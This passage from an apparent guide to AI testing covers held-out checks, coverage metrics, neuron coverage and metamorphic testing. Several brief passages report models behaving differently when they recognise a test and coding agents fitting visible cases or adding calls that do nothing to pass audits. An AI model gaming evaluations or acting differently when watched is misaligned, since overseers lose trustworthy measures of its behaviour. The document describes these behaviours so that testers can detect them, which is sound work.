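Work aimed at visible benchmarks can also produce general improvements. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce faults such as deception, using several publicly available safety benchmarks at once. The best methods worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers could show this only because they had kept some tests out of development.

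Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that sided with a user over a grader because they identified the conflict as a test. A good result in such a test may not predict how the model behaves in ordinary use. Testers can therefore treat realism as a test condition, like wording or tools, by varying how closely a scenario resembles real use and comparing the results. They can also measure realism separately. Rosu and Wang measured it for their auditor, whose realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0 during training, compared with 13.1 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

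### Checks that exposed the problem

Held-out requirements revealed most of the failures in *AgentSWE*. A customer can use the same approach by stating every requirement but supplying examples for only some of them. The held-out cases should cover both the requirements that had examples, using new inputs, and those that had none. Scoring the two groups separately helps identify the cause of a failure.

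| Visible cases | New inputs, same requirements | Requirements without examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The product does what the customer asked |
| High | Low | Low | The builder fitted the visible cases |
| High | High | Low | The builder neglected whatever had no example |
| Low | Low | Low | The product doesn't work |

Requirements that don't show in behaviour, such as reusability, need an audit of the product itself. Ma and colleagues checked narrowly whether the library contained working code for a given function and whether the demonstration called it. A script could check both. A general review of code quality may be much less useful. In *AgentSWE*, a model graded the source code of newly created agents without running it. Excluding Qwen3.6, agents that scored zero on held-out cases averaged 44.2 for their code, and the others averaged 45.8.

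Disabling parts of a system, known as ablation, provides evidence that reading the code can't. Unlike a test for brittleness, ablation makes a change that should affect the result, so an unchanged result is the warning sign.

The same idea can expose ineffective tests. Coding agents often write a test for their own repair, but the test may contain the same mistake as the repair. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran each such test twice, once with the repair and once without it. A test that passed both times received no credit, because it hadn't detected the original fault. A search using this and other checks solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46.8% for eight ordinary attempts per task, and took about half as many steps.

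Mohsin and colleagues also trained an agent to write tests that reject deliberately broken versions of a repair. Among the repairs its tests accepted, the share that were correct rose from 26.8% to 41.7%. Most accepted repairs were still wrong, so the tests an agent writes for its own work can't replace independent tests.

Audits and ablations can also become targets if the builder sees their results. A coding agent that knows that its customer will count calls to the library could add calls that do nothing. Disabling the library would expose those calls if the customer runs this ablation on the finished product and keeps the results out of development.

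## Measuring which situations a test set covers

Checks kept out of development can't reveal failures in situations they don't include. A team can measure how much its tests leave out only if it first defines the full set of situations they should cover. Knowing that it ran 5,000 tests isn't enough. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) explain that the number of kilometres driven or scenarios simulated can't measure coverage because it has no upper limit, and that the number of failures found can't because nobody knows the total. A useful measure needs a finite denominator, and a team should be able to reach 100% in practice.

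### Building the denominator

A team can build a denominator in four steps:

1. List the factors that could affect whether the system succeeds.
2. Divide each factor into a few values.
3. Exclude combinations that can't occur.
4. Count the combinations that remain.

*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives a software example with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases, which make 36 combinations. One browser can't use one of the networks under Linux, which rules out two combinations (one for each database) and leaves 34.

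For automated vehicles, the established starting point for the list of factors is the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. These include road types, weather, time of day and traffic. Conditions outside the domain don't belong in the denominator when calculating coverage. Standards mostly describe these domains in ordinary language, so *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) proposes a machine-readable format that makes it easier to link each test to the conditions it covers.

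De Gelder and colleagues measured coverage in recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways. They used ten categories of scenario, such as following a car at a steady speed, and 18 tags for the type, position and movement of nearby vehicles. All 180 combinations of category and tag appeared at least ten times, so coverage was 100%. But none of the tags described weather, light or the type of road, so the figure doesn't measure coverage of rain, darkness or city streets.

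*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes defining operating conditions for AI systems in general. For an online shop's language assistant, a simple list might look like this:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Request | Refund, late parcel, product advice |
| Language | English, Spanish |
| Point in the conversation | First message, after a long exchange |
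| Order lookup tool | Working, down |

These values make 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, all of them possible. Adding the channel (chat or phone) and whether the customer attaches a photo raises the total to 96, but nobody can attach a photo to a phone call, so 24 of these are impossible and 72 remain. The team should exclude only impossible combinations and keep those that merely seem unreasonable. For example, a customer who has never ordered anything can still ask for a refund, and the assistant needs to handle that request.

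### Covering pairs instead of every combination

Full combinations quickly become too numerous to test. Ten factors with four values each make more than a million. Combinatorial testing therefore looks at smaller groups of factors:

t-way coverage = combinations of values of t factors that appear in at least one test ÷ all possible combinations of values of t factors

With t = 2, this is the share of pairs covered. In the assistant's original list, the request forms 3 × 2 = 6 pairs with each of the other three factors, or 18 in total. Those three factors form 4 pairs with one another in each of three ways, or 12. That makes 30 pairs, and six tests can cover them all:

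| Test | Request | Language | Point in the conversation | Order lookup tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund | English | First message | Working |
| 2 | Refund | Spanish | Long exchange | Down |
| 3 | Late parcel | English | Long exchange | Down |
| 4 | Late parcel | Spanish | First message | Working |
| 5 | Product advice | English | First message | Down |
| 6 | Product advice | Spanish | Long exchange | Working |

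The same factors make 44 three-way combinations. Each test contains four of them, and the six tests cover 24 (55%), the most that six tests can. For example, no test has an English-speaking customer asking for a refund while the lookup tool is down, although every pair within that combination appears in at least one test. If the assistant fails only when all three conditions occur together, these tests will miss the failure.

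Pairs are a popular choice because testing them can detect many of the faults in ordinary software. Qin and colleagues cite studies of fault reports which found that testing all pairs could have detected over 70% of faults, and testing all three-way combinations about 90%. In their own study of eight open-source projects, combination coverage was a valid predictor of how many faults a test set found. Even careful engineers can leave pairs out. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft NIST paper, describes nearly 7,500 tests for a NASA mission that still missed some pairs. Engineers' tests at the train manufacturer Bombardier covered on average 78.6% of pairs and 57% of three-way combinations.

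Pair coverage appears to be less effective for AI models, whose failures may depend on small details of an input. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. It altered each picture in five ways, such as blurring, and each question in five ways, such as adding typos, with four strengths for every change. This gave 40 single changes and 400 combinations of a picture change and a text change. Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly in the original form and after each single change, 26 to 29% were answered incorrectly under at least one combination, although the models failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests.

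Wan and Wang compared ways to find the vulnerable questions using only 25 tests per question, each combining a picture change with a text change. The pairwise sets covered every pair of values among four factors: the type and strength of the picture change and of the text change.

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Vulnerable questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Vulnerable questions found, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
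| At random | 43% | 44% |
| To cover all pairs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| In an order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

Covering pairs worked better than choosing at random, but much worse than using knowledge of where models fail. A pairwise set includes blur with typos at least once, but perhaps not at the strengths that cause a particular failure. The learned order requires full results from earlier models. Collecting those results from scratch would take hundreds of thousands of model calls, so the learned order mainly suits teams that already have them.

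### Combinations missing from the training data

A team can also compare two sets of data with each other. Combinatorial coverage difference, which Kuhn and colleagues describe, measures how many combinations in one set are missing from another:

coverage difference = combinations that appear in set B but not in set A ÷ all combinations that appear in set B

If A is the training data and B is a sample of deployment data, the coverage difference is the share of combinations in B that are absent from A. If the shop's logs contain 28 of the 30 pairs, and 7 of those 28 are absent from the training data, the coverage difference is 25%. Both sets may contain every individual value and still differ in their combinations. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a vehicle simulation that includes snow under cloudy skies and dry roads in sunshine, but never snow in sunshine.

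The order of A and B matters. Swapping them gives the share of training combinations that don't appear in deployment, which usually differs from the share of deployment combinations that don't appear in training.

### Whether these gaps predict failures

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: which digit it was, whether that digit normally contains a closed loop, how dark the image was, and which of 25 regions it fell into when a second network compressed it into a few numbers. They counted an image as uncovered if at least two of its factor values never appeared together in an upright image.

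| Rotation | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images | Pairs in rotated images absent from upright ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 96% | 81% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 76% | 51% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 49% | 18% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 31% | 10% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 24% | 9% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 21% | 9% | 9% |

At every angle, the classifier did much worse on uncovered images, so the gaps identified harder cases. But they were a poor guide to overall performance. The share of new pairs stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell sharply. At 90°, more than two thirds of the images counted as covered, but the classifier classified only 21% of those correctly. The reverse measure, the share of upright pairs absent from the rotated images, tracked the drop in accuracy better, rising steadily from 4% to 28%.

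The result also depended on including the compressed-image region as a factor. Without it, the researchers found no correlation between coverage and error, because the other factors hardly change when an image rotates. Another factor was the correct digit, so a team could not calculate this measure for deployment images until someone labelled them.

*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) is a later, broader study of six datasets, but it is weak evidence that coverage gaps predict errors because its measure depends on group size. The study divided test cases into those a classifier got right and those it got wrong, and calculated what share of the training combinations was missing from each group. More were usually missing from the wrong answers. But an accurate classifier makes few errors, and a small group of cases will contain fewer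 combinations whatever the cause of the errors. Group size alone would also produce two other results in the study: the difference grew with accuracy, and the one classifier with almost no difference was right 48% of the time, so its two groups were nearly equal in size.

The measure has had some practical success with aerial images. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, describe a model for recognising aircraft that did worse when its developers moved it from Southern to Northern California. A model trained on the northern images did no worse when moved south. The northern images covered 10% more of the southern pairs than the reverse, which fits the result, but this is a single comparison between two regions. In another experiment, adding a few images chosen to fill gaps in coverage improved a model more than adding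 the same number chosen at random.

Lanus and Freeman also describe a way to find which factors belong on the list. Researchers trained a model from scratch on data that left out one combination of values, then compared its performance on test images with and without that combination. They repeated this for other combinations. For satellite pictures of aircraft, the image resolution, the type of landscape and the hour of day all mattered, while the camera's maximum viewing angle did not. Retraining this often is practical only for small models.

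### Coverage of requirements

Coverage can also be measured against a list of requirements. If a booking system must create bookings, cancel them, pay refunds and send notifications, tests that only create and cancel bookings cover 50% of the requirements. Programmers often measure code coverage instead, which is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Code coverage can be 100% even when the program doesn't implement a requirement, because the missing feature has no lines to run.

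*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure automatically how much of the requirements a test set covers when a language model writes the program. In one example, the program must average the whole numbers from n to m, round the result and convert it to binary, or return −1 if n is greater than m. If a program omits the last rule, tests with n = 1, m = 5 and with n = 7, m = 13 still run every line and pass. The fault appears only in a test where n is greater than m, such as n = 7, m = 5.

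To decide which requirements a test covers, the method takes these steps:

1. Split the task description into separate requirements.
2. Ask a language model whether the test follows from the description, and record its surprise, −log p, where p is the probability it gives to "yes".
3. Emphasise one requirement by increasing the weight that the model's attention mechanism gives to those words, and measure the surprise again.
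4. Count the requirement as covered if the surprise falls by more than a set threshold.

Suppose p rises from 0.80 to 0.88 when the method emphasises the rule about −1. The surprise then falls from 0.22 to 0.13. This drop of 0.09 exceeds a threshold of 0.05, so the test covers that rule. Prompt coverage is the fraction of requirements that at least one test covers.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1-nano write extra tests for faulty programs that an initial set of tests had missed. They guided it with either code coverage or prompt coverage.

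| Benchmark | Faulty programs | Detected with code coverage | Detected with prompt coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 88 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 68 | 23.5% | 57.4% |

The coverage measure may not account for all of this large difference. GPT-4.1-nano received the faulty program with its unused lines marked when guided by code coverage, but the task description with the uncovered requirements marked when guided by prompt coverage. A model that reads faulty code may write tests that expect the faulty answer. On HumanEval+, the tests guided by code coverage made the faulty program behave differently from a correct one in 61% of cases, but correctly flagged the fault in only 18%. Tests written from the unmarked task description would have shown how much the marks helped.

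Code coverage also led to nine faults that prompt coverage missed, so it makes sense to use both. Tambon and colleagues tested only short Python tasks and acknowledge that results may differ for long requirements documents. Prompt coverage also needs access to a model's internal attention, which commercial services don't usually provide. For a long specification, linking each requirement to its tests by hand may still give a more reliable figure.

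### Checklists of behaviours

Some requirements concern general abilities, such as understanding "not" or handling dates, which affect many kinds of request. A behaviour checklist gives each ability its own tests. CheckList, which Wan and Wang cite as an example of this approach, organises tests by ability and by type of test. For the shop's assistant, part of a checklist might look like this:

| Ability | Simple case | Change that should not matter | Change that should matter |
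|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "I don't want a refund, I want a replacement" | Name a different product | Remove "don't" and the second half |
| Dates | A return on day 10 of a 30-day period | Write "ten days ago" instead of the date | Move the purchase back to day 40 |
| Privacy | A stranger asks for a customer's address | Ask in Spanish | The customer proves who they are |

A team can report how many of the grid's nine cells have tests and how many of those tests pass. The last column is easy to neglect. An assistant that refuses every request for an address would pass the first two privacy tests and fail the third.

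A checklist makes faults easier to diagnose because each test checks one ability. For the same reason, it can miss faults that appear only when a customer combines a negation, a date and a change of subject in one message. It therefore works best alongside tests of combinations and real conversations.

### Scores for small subgroups

Once a team has labelled its test cases by factor, it can report a score for each group as well as an average, but the groups soon become tiny. If 1,000 test cases fall evenly into the assistant's 24 combinations, each has about 42. At an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error for one group is about 9 points. Even if the assistant is equally accurate in every group, the lowest of the 24 scores will on average be about 80% by chance.

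A perfect score on a small group of cases can also mislead, because the assistant's true accuracy could be much lower. An assistant that is right 69% of the time would get all eight cases in a group right about once in 20 attempts.

Reporting scores for pairs of factors instead of full combinations gives larger groups. Spanish conversations with the lookup tool down would include about 250 of the 1,000 cases, which reduces the margin of error to under 4 points. A failure that affects only refunds may not show up in the larger group's score, so a team that suspects such a failure should collect more refund cases for that group. The team should report the number of cases with every subgroup score and retest the worst group on new cases, as it would the worst prompt format.

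### What a high coverage figure can hide

The most serious gap may be a factor that nobody listed, because coverage is measured only against listed factors. De Gelder and colleagues partially checked for this by calculating what share of the recorded time matched any of their ten scenario categories. About 25% matched none. During that time, there was either no other vehicle nearby or none that fitted a category. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead raised the matched share to 100%. A team with a language assistant could similarly read a random sample of conversations and count those that fit no listed type of request.

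This check finds missing values, such as a new type of request, more easily than missing factors, such as the customer's mood. If the list omits mood, every conversation might still fit it even though the assistant fails whenever a customer is angry. If the assistant passes some Spanish refund requests and fails others under the same listed conditions, the team should look for a difference between them that the list leaves out.

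Values can also be too broad. Suppose a driving system misses 2% of pedestrians on lit roads at night and 30% on unlit ones. A test set with only lit roads would still count as covering "night". Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, suggests dividing each group until the failure rate within it is likely to be uniform, but acknowledges that teams can rarely do this systematically. Finer divisions also increase the number of combinations against which coverage is measured. Four factors with two values each make 16 combinations, and dividing every value in two makes 256.

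Testing only the most extreme value doesn't solve this problem. Wan and Wang found that 11 to 14% of the questions that had also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength failed at some other combination of strengths. The edits at each strength fell in different places, so a weaker edit could damage a word that a stronger one had left unchanged.

Another weakness is that one test is enough to cover a combination. If the assistant fails 10% of the time under certain conditions, a single test will pass 90% of the time. De Gelder and colleagues' formula allows a team to require n cases in each cell:

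coverage(n) = sum over all cells of min(n, cases in the cell) ÷ (n × number of cells)

If n is the target number of cases per cell, three cells with 12, 10 and 2 cases have 100% coverage when n is 1, but (10 + 10 + 2) ÷ 30 = 73% when n is 10. The extra two cases in the first cell don't make up for the shortage in the third. The right value of n depends on how rare a failure the team needs to find. A system can still fail the tests in a covered cell, so a report should include both coverage and test results.

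Unrealistic tests can raise coverage without adding useful evidence. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, Dola (2023) notes that some programs create invalid images by altering individual pixels, which wastes testing time and inflates coverage, including coverage of a network's internal neurons. Dola's method filters these images out and uses a generative model to learn the factors that vary among the valid images. This helps when nobody can write a sensible list of factors by hand, but the learned factors may be hard to interpret.

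### Weighting by frequency and harm

Plain coverage gives every cell the same weight, however rare or dangerous it is. Wiesbrock uses a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs to show how much the mix of cases can matter. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. If real use involves four cats for every three dogs, the correct figure is 90.7%, which a tester could get from either set by weighting the results to match that ratio.

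Wiesbrock concludes that test cases should occur in the same proportions as in use, and criticises combinatorial testing for ignoring those proportions. A proportional sample is right for estimating how often a system will fail. It is less suited to finding failures, because most of its tests cover common cases and it may contain no examples of a rare but dangerous one. A team can estimate the failure rate from a random sample of real use, and also test rare combinations and report those results separately.

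Weights can also be applied to coverage itself. Here are invented figures for four situations that the shop's assistant might meet, of which the team has tested the first three:

| Situation | Share of use | Harm from a failure | Share × harm | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product advice | 70% | 1 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Late parcel | 25% | 2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Refund, lookup tool working | 4% | 20 | 0.8 | Yes |
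| Refund, lookup tool down | 1% | 100 | 1.0 | No |

The test set covers 75% of the situations. Weighted by frequency, coverage is 99%, which makes the gap look trivial. Weighted by both frequency and harm, coverage is 2.0 ÷ 3.0 = 67%, and the untested situation has the largest weight.

For driving simulations, *WM-Cov* (2026) combines weighted coverage of single factors with coverage of pairs, and *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives more weight to dangerous combinations, such as high speed with little time before a collision. For agents, *AgentAssay* (2026) multiplies five kinds of coverage together and takes the fifth root, so the total is zero if any one of them is zero. One low score reduces the total more than it would in an ordinary average, but four scores of 100% and one of 20% still give 72%.

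The weights are often guesses. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) weights results by how often each subject comes up in use, but it lacked usage data, so its experiments used the sizes of benchmark datasets instead, which don't measure how often users ask about each subject. For an existing product, logs can supply better frequencies. Estimates of harm depend on judgement, so a team should check whether doubling or halving them changes its conclusions.

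For the most dangerous situations, a required list of tests is safer than any weighted average, because with a list, good coverage elsewhere can't make up for a missing test. For the rest, a list of untested combinations, sorted from highest weight to lowest, is more useful than a single percentage, because developers can write the missing tests in that order.

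## Measuring coverage inside a neural network

A team's list of situations may leave out the factor that matters most. Since 2017, researchers have tried to avoid this problem by measuring coverage inside the model itself. A neural network has a fixed number of neurons, the small units that do its calculations, so a program can compute coverage as a fraction of them, without labels or a list of situations. This fraction has turned out to be a poor guide to whether a test set will find faults, though it can help identify test sets with too little variety.

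### Neuron coverage

Code coverage tells a team almost nothing about a neural network, because nearly the same lines of code run for every input. The network's behaviour depends mainly on numbers it learned in training. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that ten random inputs ran 100% of the code in each of the 15 networks they tested. They proposed counting neurons instead:

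neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input ÷ all neurons

Here is a toy network with two input numbers, x and y, and four neurons. Each neuron does the calculation shown and replaces a negative result with 0.

| Neuron | Calculation | Test 1: x = 0.9, y = 0.2 | Test 2: x = 0.8, y = 0.4 | Test 3: x = 0.3, y = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x − y | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
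| B | y − x | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | x + y − 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| D | 1 − x − y | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0, the first test covers A and C (50%), the second adds nothing, and the third raises coverage to 100%. With a threshold of 0.6, the three tests together cover only A (25%). In some networks, Pei and colleagues also rescaled the outputs so that, for each input, the lowest output in a layer became 0 and the highest became 1. Rescaling changes B's output in the third test to 1, which raises coverage at the 0.6 threshold to 50%.

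The analogy with code is seriously flawed because a neuron below the threshold can still affect the answer, as Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) point out in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. At a threshold of 0.6, neuron C never counts as active, but its outputs of 0.1 and 0.2 would pass to the next layer. A line of code that never ran, by contrast, can't have affected any result, so the tests provide no evidence about it.

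A neuron also doesn't usually have a separate job that one strong output could test. Pei and colleagues illustrate their idea with one neuron that detects noses and another that detects the colour red, though they acknowledge that neurons don't always match features this closely. Their hypothetical network mistakes a clown with a red nose for a car. However, a photograph of an ordinary face would activate the first neuron and one of a red car would activate the second, so coverage could be complete without a test image of a clown. In the toy network, x = 0.5 and y = 0.9 would activate B and C together, which none of the three tests did even though they covered every neuron.

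### Stricter criteria

Neuron coverage can also be too easy to achieve. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, observed that a few training inputs can be enough for 100% coverage. The result depends heavily on the activation threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), 100 ordinary images covered an average of 86% of neurons across eight networks at a threshold of 0, and 1.2% at 0.75.

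Researchers responded with criteria that are harder to satisfy or that look at several neurons together:

| Criterion | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|
| K-multisection (KMNC) | Each of k equal sections of the range of outputs that a neuron produced on the training data |
| Boundary (NBC) | Outputs below or above that range |
| Strong activation (SNAC) | Outputs above that range |
| Top-k (TKNC) | Each neuron, by making it one of the k most active in its layer |
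| Surprise coverage | Each band of distance between a test's neuron outputs and those from the training data |
| Sign-sign | Each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, by switching both on or off while the rest of the first layer stays as it was |

Sun and colleagues adapted the sign-sign criterion from a rule for aviation software that requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision by itself. Criteria like this one make full coverage harder to reach, but higher coverage is useful only if the tests that achieve it also find more faults.

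### Early evidence against raising coverage

Most early studies looked for faults with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argued that this had made coverage look better than it was. Their preliminary experiments found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, while natural inputs were very sparse. Earlier methods had probably found faults by searching for adversarial examples rather than by achieving high coverage.

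An experiment by Pei and colleagues fits this account. Their program altered images of handwritten digits until similar networks disagreed about them. In three trials, also telling the program to raise neuron coverage increased coverage by only about 1 percentage point and produced 10 to 14% fewer disagreements. The researchers argued that these disagreements were more diverse, but they measured diversity by the distance between each altered image and its original, which also rises when the program makes bigger changes.

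Harel-Canada and colleagues raised coverage more systematically. They modified two standard methods for making adversarial images to also spread activity across more neurons. They then generated 2,095 test sets and calculated how coverage correlated with three desirable properties, for both methods and at four thresholds. This gave 64 results for each property. The results for naturalness came from two measures on only four of the eight networks, because the measures don't suit images of handwritten digits.

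| Property | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fooled the network | 2 | 33 |
| How natural the images looked, by automatic measures | 1 | 44 |
| How evenly the network's predictions were spread over the labels | 3 | 21 |

These results are good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target, but weaker evidence about coverage as a measurement, because the method had to both fool the network and spread its activity. As the researchers gave more weight to spreading activity, the average share of images that fooled the network fell from 65% to 35%. This trade-off may explain some of the negative correlations with faults.

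### Neural Coverage and its problems

Yuan and colleagues wanted a measure that had no threshold and took account of how neurons vary together. Their criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), appeared at a conference in 2023. For a layer with m neurons,

layer score = (1 ÷ m²) × sum of |cov(i, j)| over all i and j

Here cov(i, j) is the covariance of neurons i and j, the average product of their deviations from their means. When i and j are the same neuron, it is that neuron's variance. NLC adds the scores of all layers, and a higher total should mean a more varied test set.

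The formula can give a lower score when the tests become more varied. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two tests produce the outputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both variances are 1 and the covariance is 1, so the score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1. Adding two tests with outputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) leaves the variances at 1 but reduces the covariance to 0, so the score falls to 0.5.

Yuan and colleagues avoided such falls by ignoring any new test that would lower the score. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, January 2026) showed that this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In their example, four tests give a neuron outputs of 10, −10, 5 and −5. If 10 and −10 come first, the variance is 100 and the other two tests are ignored. If 5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the variance is 62.5. When the researchers shuffled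 real test sets 20 times, the lowest NLC score was up to 10.4% below the highest.

Kim and colleagues also found that NLC has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing. The last layer supplied over 89% of the total in every network they examined, so the other layers barely affected it. They suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the outputs fill. In the two-neuron example, the determinant correctly rises from 0 to 1 when the extra tests are added. But it takes longer to compute, and new tests can still lower it.

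The evidence for NLC relied on the assumption that a real test set should score higher than sets of altered copies. For a model that classified film reviews, Yuan and colleagues compared the real test set with sets made by repeatedly shuffling the words of 100 reviews. NLC was 1,280 for the real set, 133 for a shuffled set ten times as large, and 11 for a shuffled set of the same size. Most other criteria gave the largest set the highest score. Kim and colleagues object that altered copies can still produce varied activity inside a network, and that variety isn't the same as coverage or the ability to find faults. They made 101 deliberately faulty versions of an image classifier. The original test set exposed 44 of them, and a set of slightly altered images, which Yuan and colleagues' ranking would place lower, exposed 46. These nearly equal results are a reason to doubt the ranking.

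Kim and colleagues tested only three image classifiers, all with designs from before 2020. Their mathematical objections don't depend on the model, but the 10.4% and 89% figures may not apply to newer classifiers.

### Coverage in language models

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage criteria, including NLC, on transformer language models. The models were BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA, released between 2018 and 2023, with 12 million to 7 billion parameters. They examined whether coverage reflects how well a test set reveals errors, how varied its texts are and how balanced its categories are, and whether coverage can guide the creation of new tests.

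To answer the first question, the researchers started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They added either 5,000 adversarial versions, which changed the model's answer, or 5,000 versions with similar small edits that didn't. Both sets raised most coverage scores, but the adversarial texts raised them by only about 0.3 percentage points more on average. For example, SNAC rose by 22.6 points with adversarial texts and 21.8 with harmless edits in GPT-2-type and LLaMA-type models. The increase in coverage therefore came almost entirely from adding new text rather than from the model's errors.

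Coverage reflected variety better. The researchers compared a set of real texts with two sets of near-copies made from a small sample, one the same size and one larger. The real texts scored highest and the smaller set of near-copies lowest in 44 of the 55 comparisons in their tables. NLC and a variant of it were the least reliable, producing this order in only 4 of 10 comparisons. Kim and colleagues dispute this kind of ranking, and the contrast was so extreme that a simple check for duplicates might also have found the near-copies.

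Coverage also reflected the balance of categories in 30 of 33 comparisons. It was usually lowest for 2,500 texts from one category, higher for 5,000 from the same category, and highest for 5,000 from two. A team with labels can count the categories directly, so this result matters mainly for unlabelled data.

To answer the fourth question, the researchers generated 10,000 altered texts with each of several methods. The guided methods kept the texts that raised coverage and altered them further.

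| Method | Texts that changed the model's answer | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 | Not given |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Guided by NBC | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Guided by SNAC | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

The gain from neuron coverage alone is small enough to be due to chance. Testing with all three criteria found 29% more adversarial texts than random changes did, but the random method could have found as many by generating about 12,900 texts instead of 10,000. Without running times for both methods, the results don't show which one finds more faults per hour.

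Ren and colleagues found similar patterns in models of different sizes, but even the largest is small by current standards. They also averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text, which can hide a neuron that responds strongly to a single word. The results justify caution with newer models, but they don't show how well coverage would work on them.

### Measuring the variety of inputs instead

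Input-diversity measures need no access to a model's neurons, because they compare the test inputs with one another. Geometric diversity represents each input as a list of features, which a separate model can supply, and measures the volume that these lists span. For two lists of length 1 with similarity s, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the determinant is

1 − s²

Two unrelated images score 1, two with a similarity of 0.5 score 0.75, and two identical images score 0. Near-copies therefore add almost nothing. The determinant is always 0 if there are more inputs than features, so it suits fairly small test sets.

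*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared such measures with internal coverage on several image datasets and networks. Test sets with higher geometric diversity revealed more faults, but didn't have higher coverage, which was a less reliable guide to faults. These results seem to conflict with Ren and colleagues' findings, but their near-copies differed sharply from real texts. Coverage may detect a contrast that large but miss the smaller differences between ordinary test sets. The type of model could also matter, since the diversity study used only images.

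Invalid inputs can inflate diversity just as they inflate coverage, so a team should remove them first.

### Uses that remain

Internal coverage can still help a team check whether a test generator is producing near-copies. In Ren and colleagues' experiment with BERT, SNAC was 50% for real texts and 32% for the same number of near-copies. A team could compare SNAC for 5,000 generated tests and 5,000 real inputs, using the same model and threshold. A much lower score for the generated tests would be a reason to look for near-copies among them.

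The boundary criteria can also pick out unusual inputs for a person to review. Harmless edits triggered them almost as often as adversarial ones, so an alert means the input is unfamiliar, not that the model got it wrong.

Before using coverage to choose tests, a team can check whether it helps. Kim and colleagues recommend judging criteria by how well they expose real or planted faults. The team could make faulty copies of its model, then choose three sets of 500 tests, one by coverage, one by input diversity and one at random. If the set chosen by coverage doesn't expose more faults than the random one, the extra computation isn't worthwhile.

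## Searching for rare failures and estimating how many remain

A team can't learn where its system fails from coverage figures, whether they count listed situations or neurons. Testers can search for failures that nobody thought to list by using programs that generate new inputs, as in metamorphic testing, fuzzing and adaptive stress testing. When tests find nothing, the team still needs a different kind of test to estimate how common failures could be.

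### Checking relations instead of answers

Most test items need a known correct answer, which usually means paying someone to write it. Metamorphic testing doesn't need one, because the tester compares the outputs for two related inputs and has to know only how they should be related. The simplest relation, used in rewording tests, is that the answer should stay the same, but for other relations the answer should change in a particular way.

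| Task | Change to the input | Expected effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a review's tone | Add emphasis, so "good" becomes "really good" | Stronger tone |
| Check a claim | Join a false claim to another claim | Still false |
| Name the relation of Ana to Ben in "Ana manages Ben" | Ask for the relation of Ben to Ana | The opposite relation |

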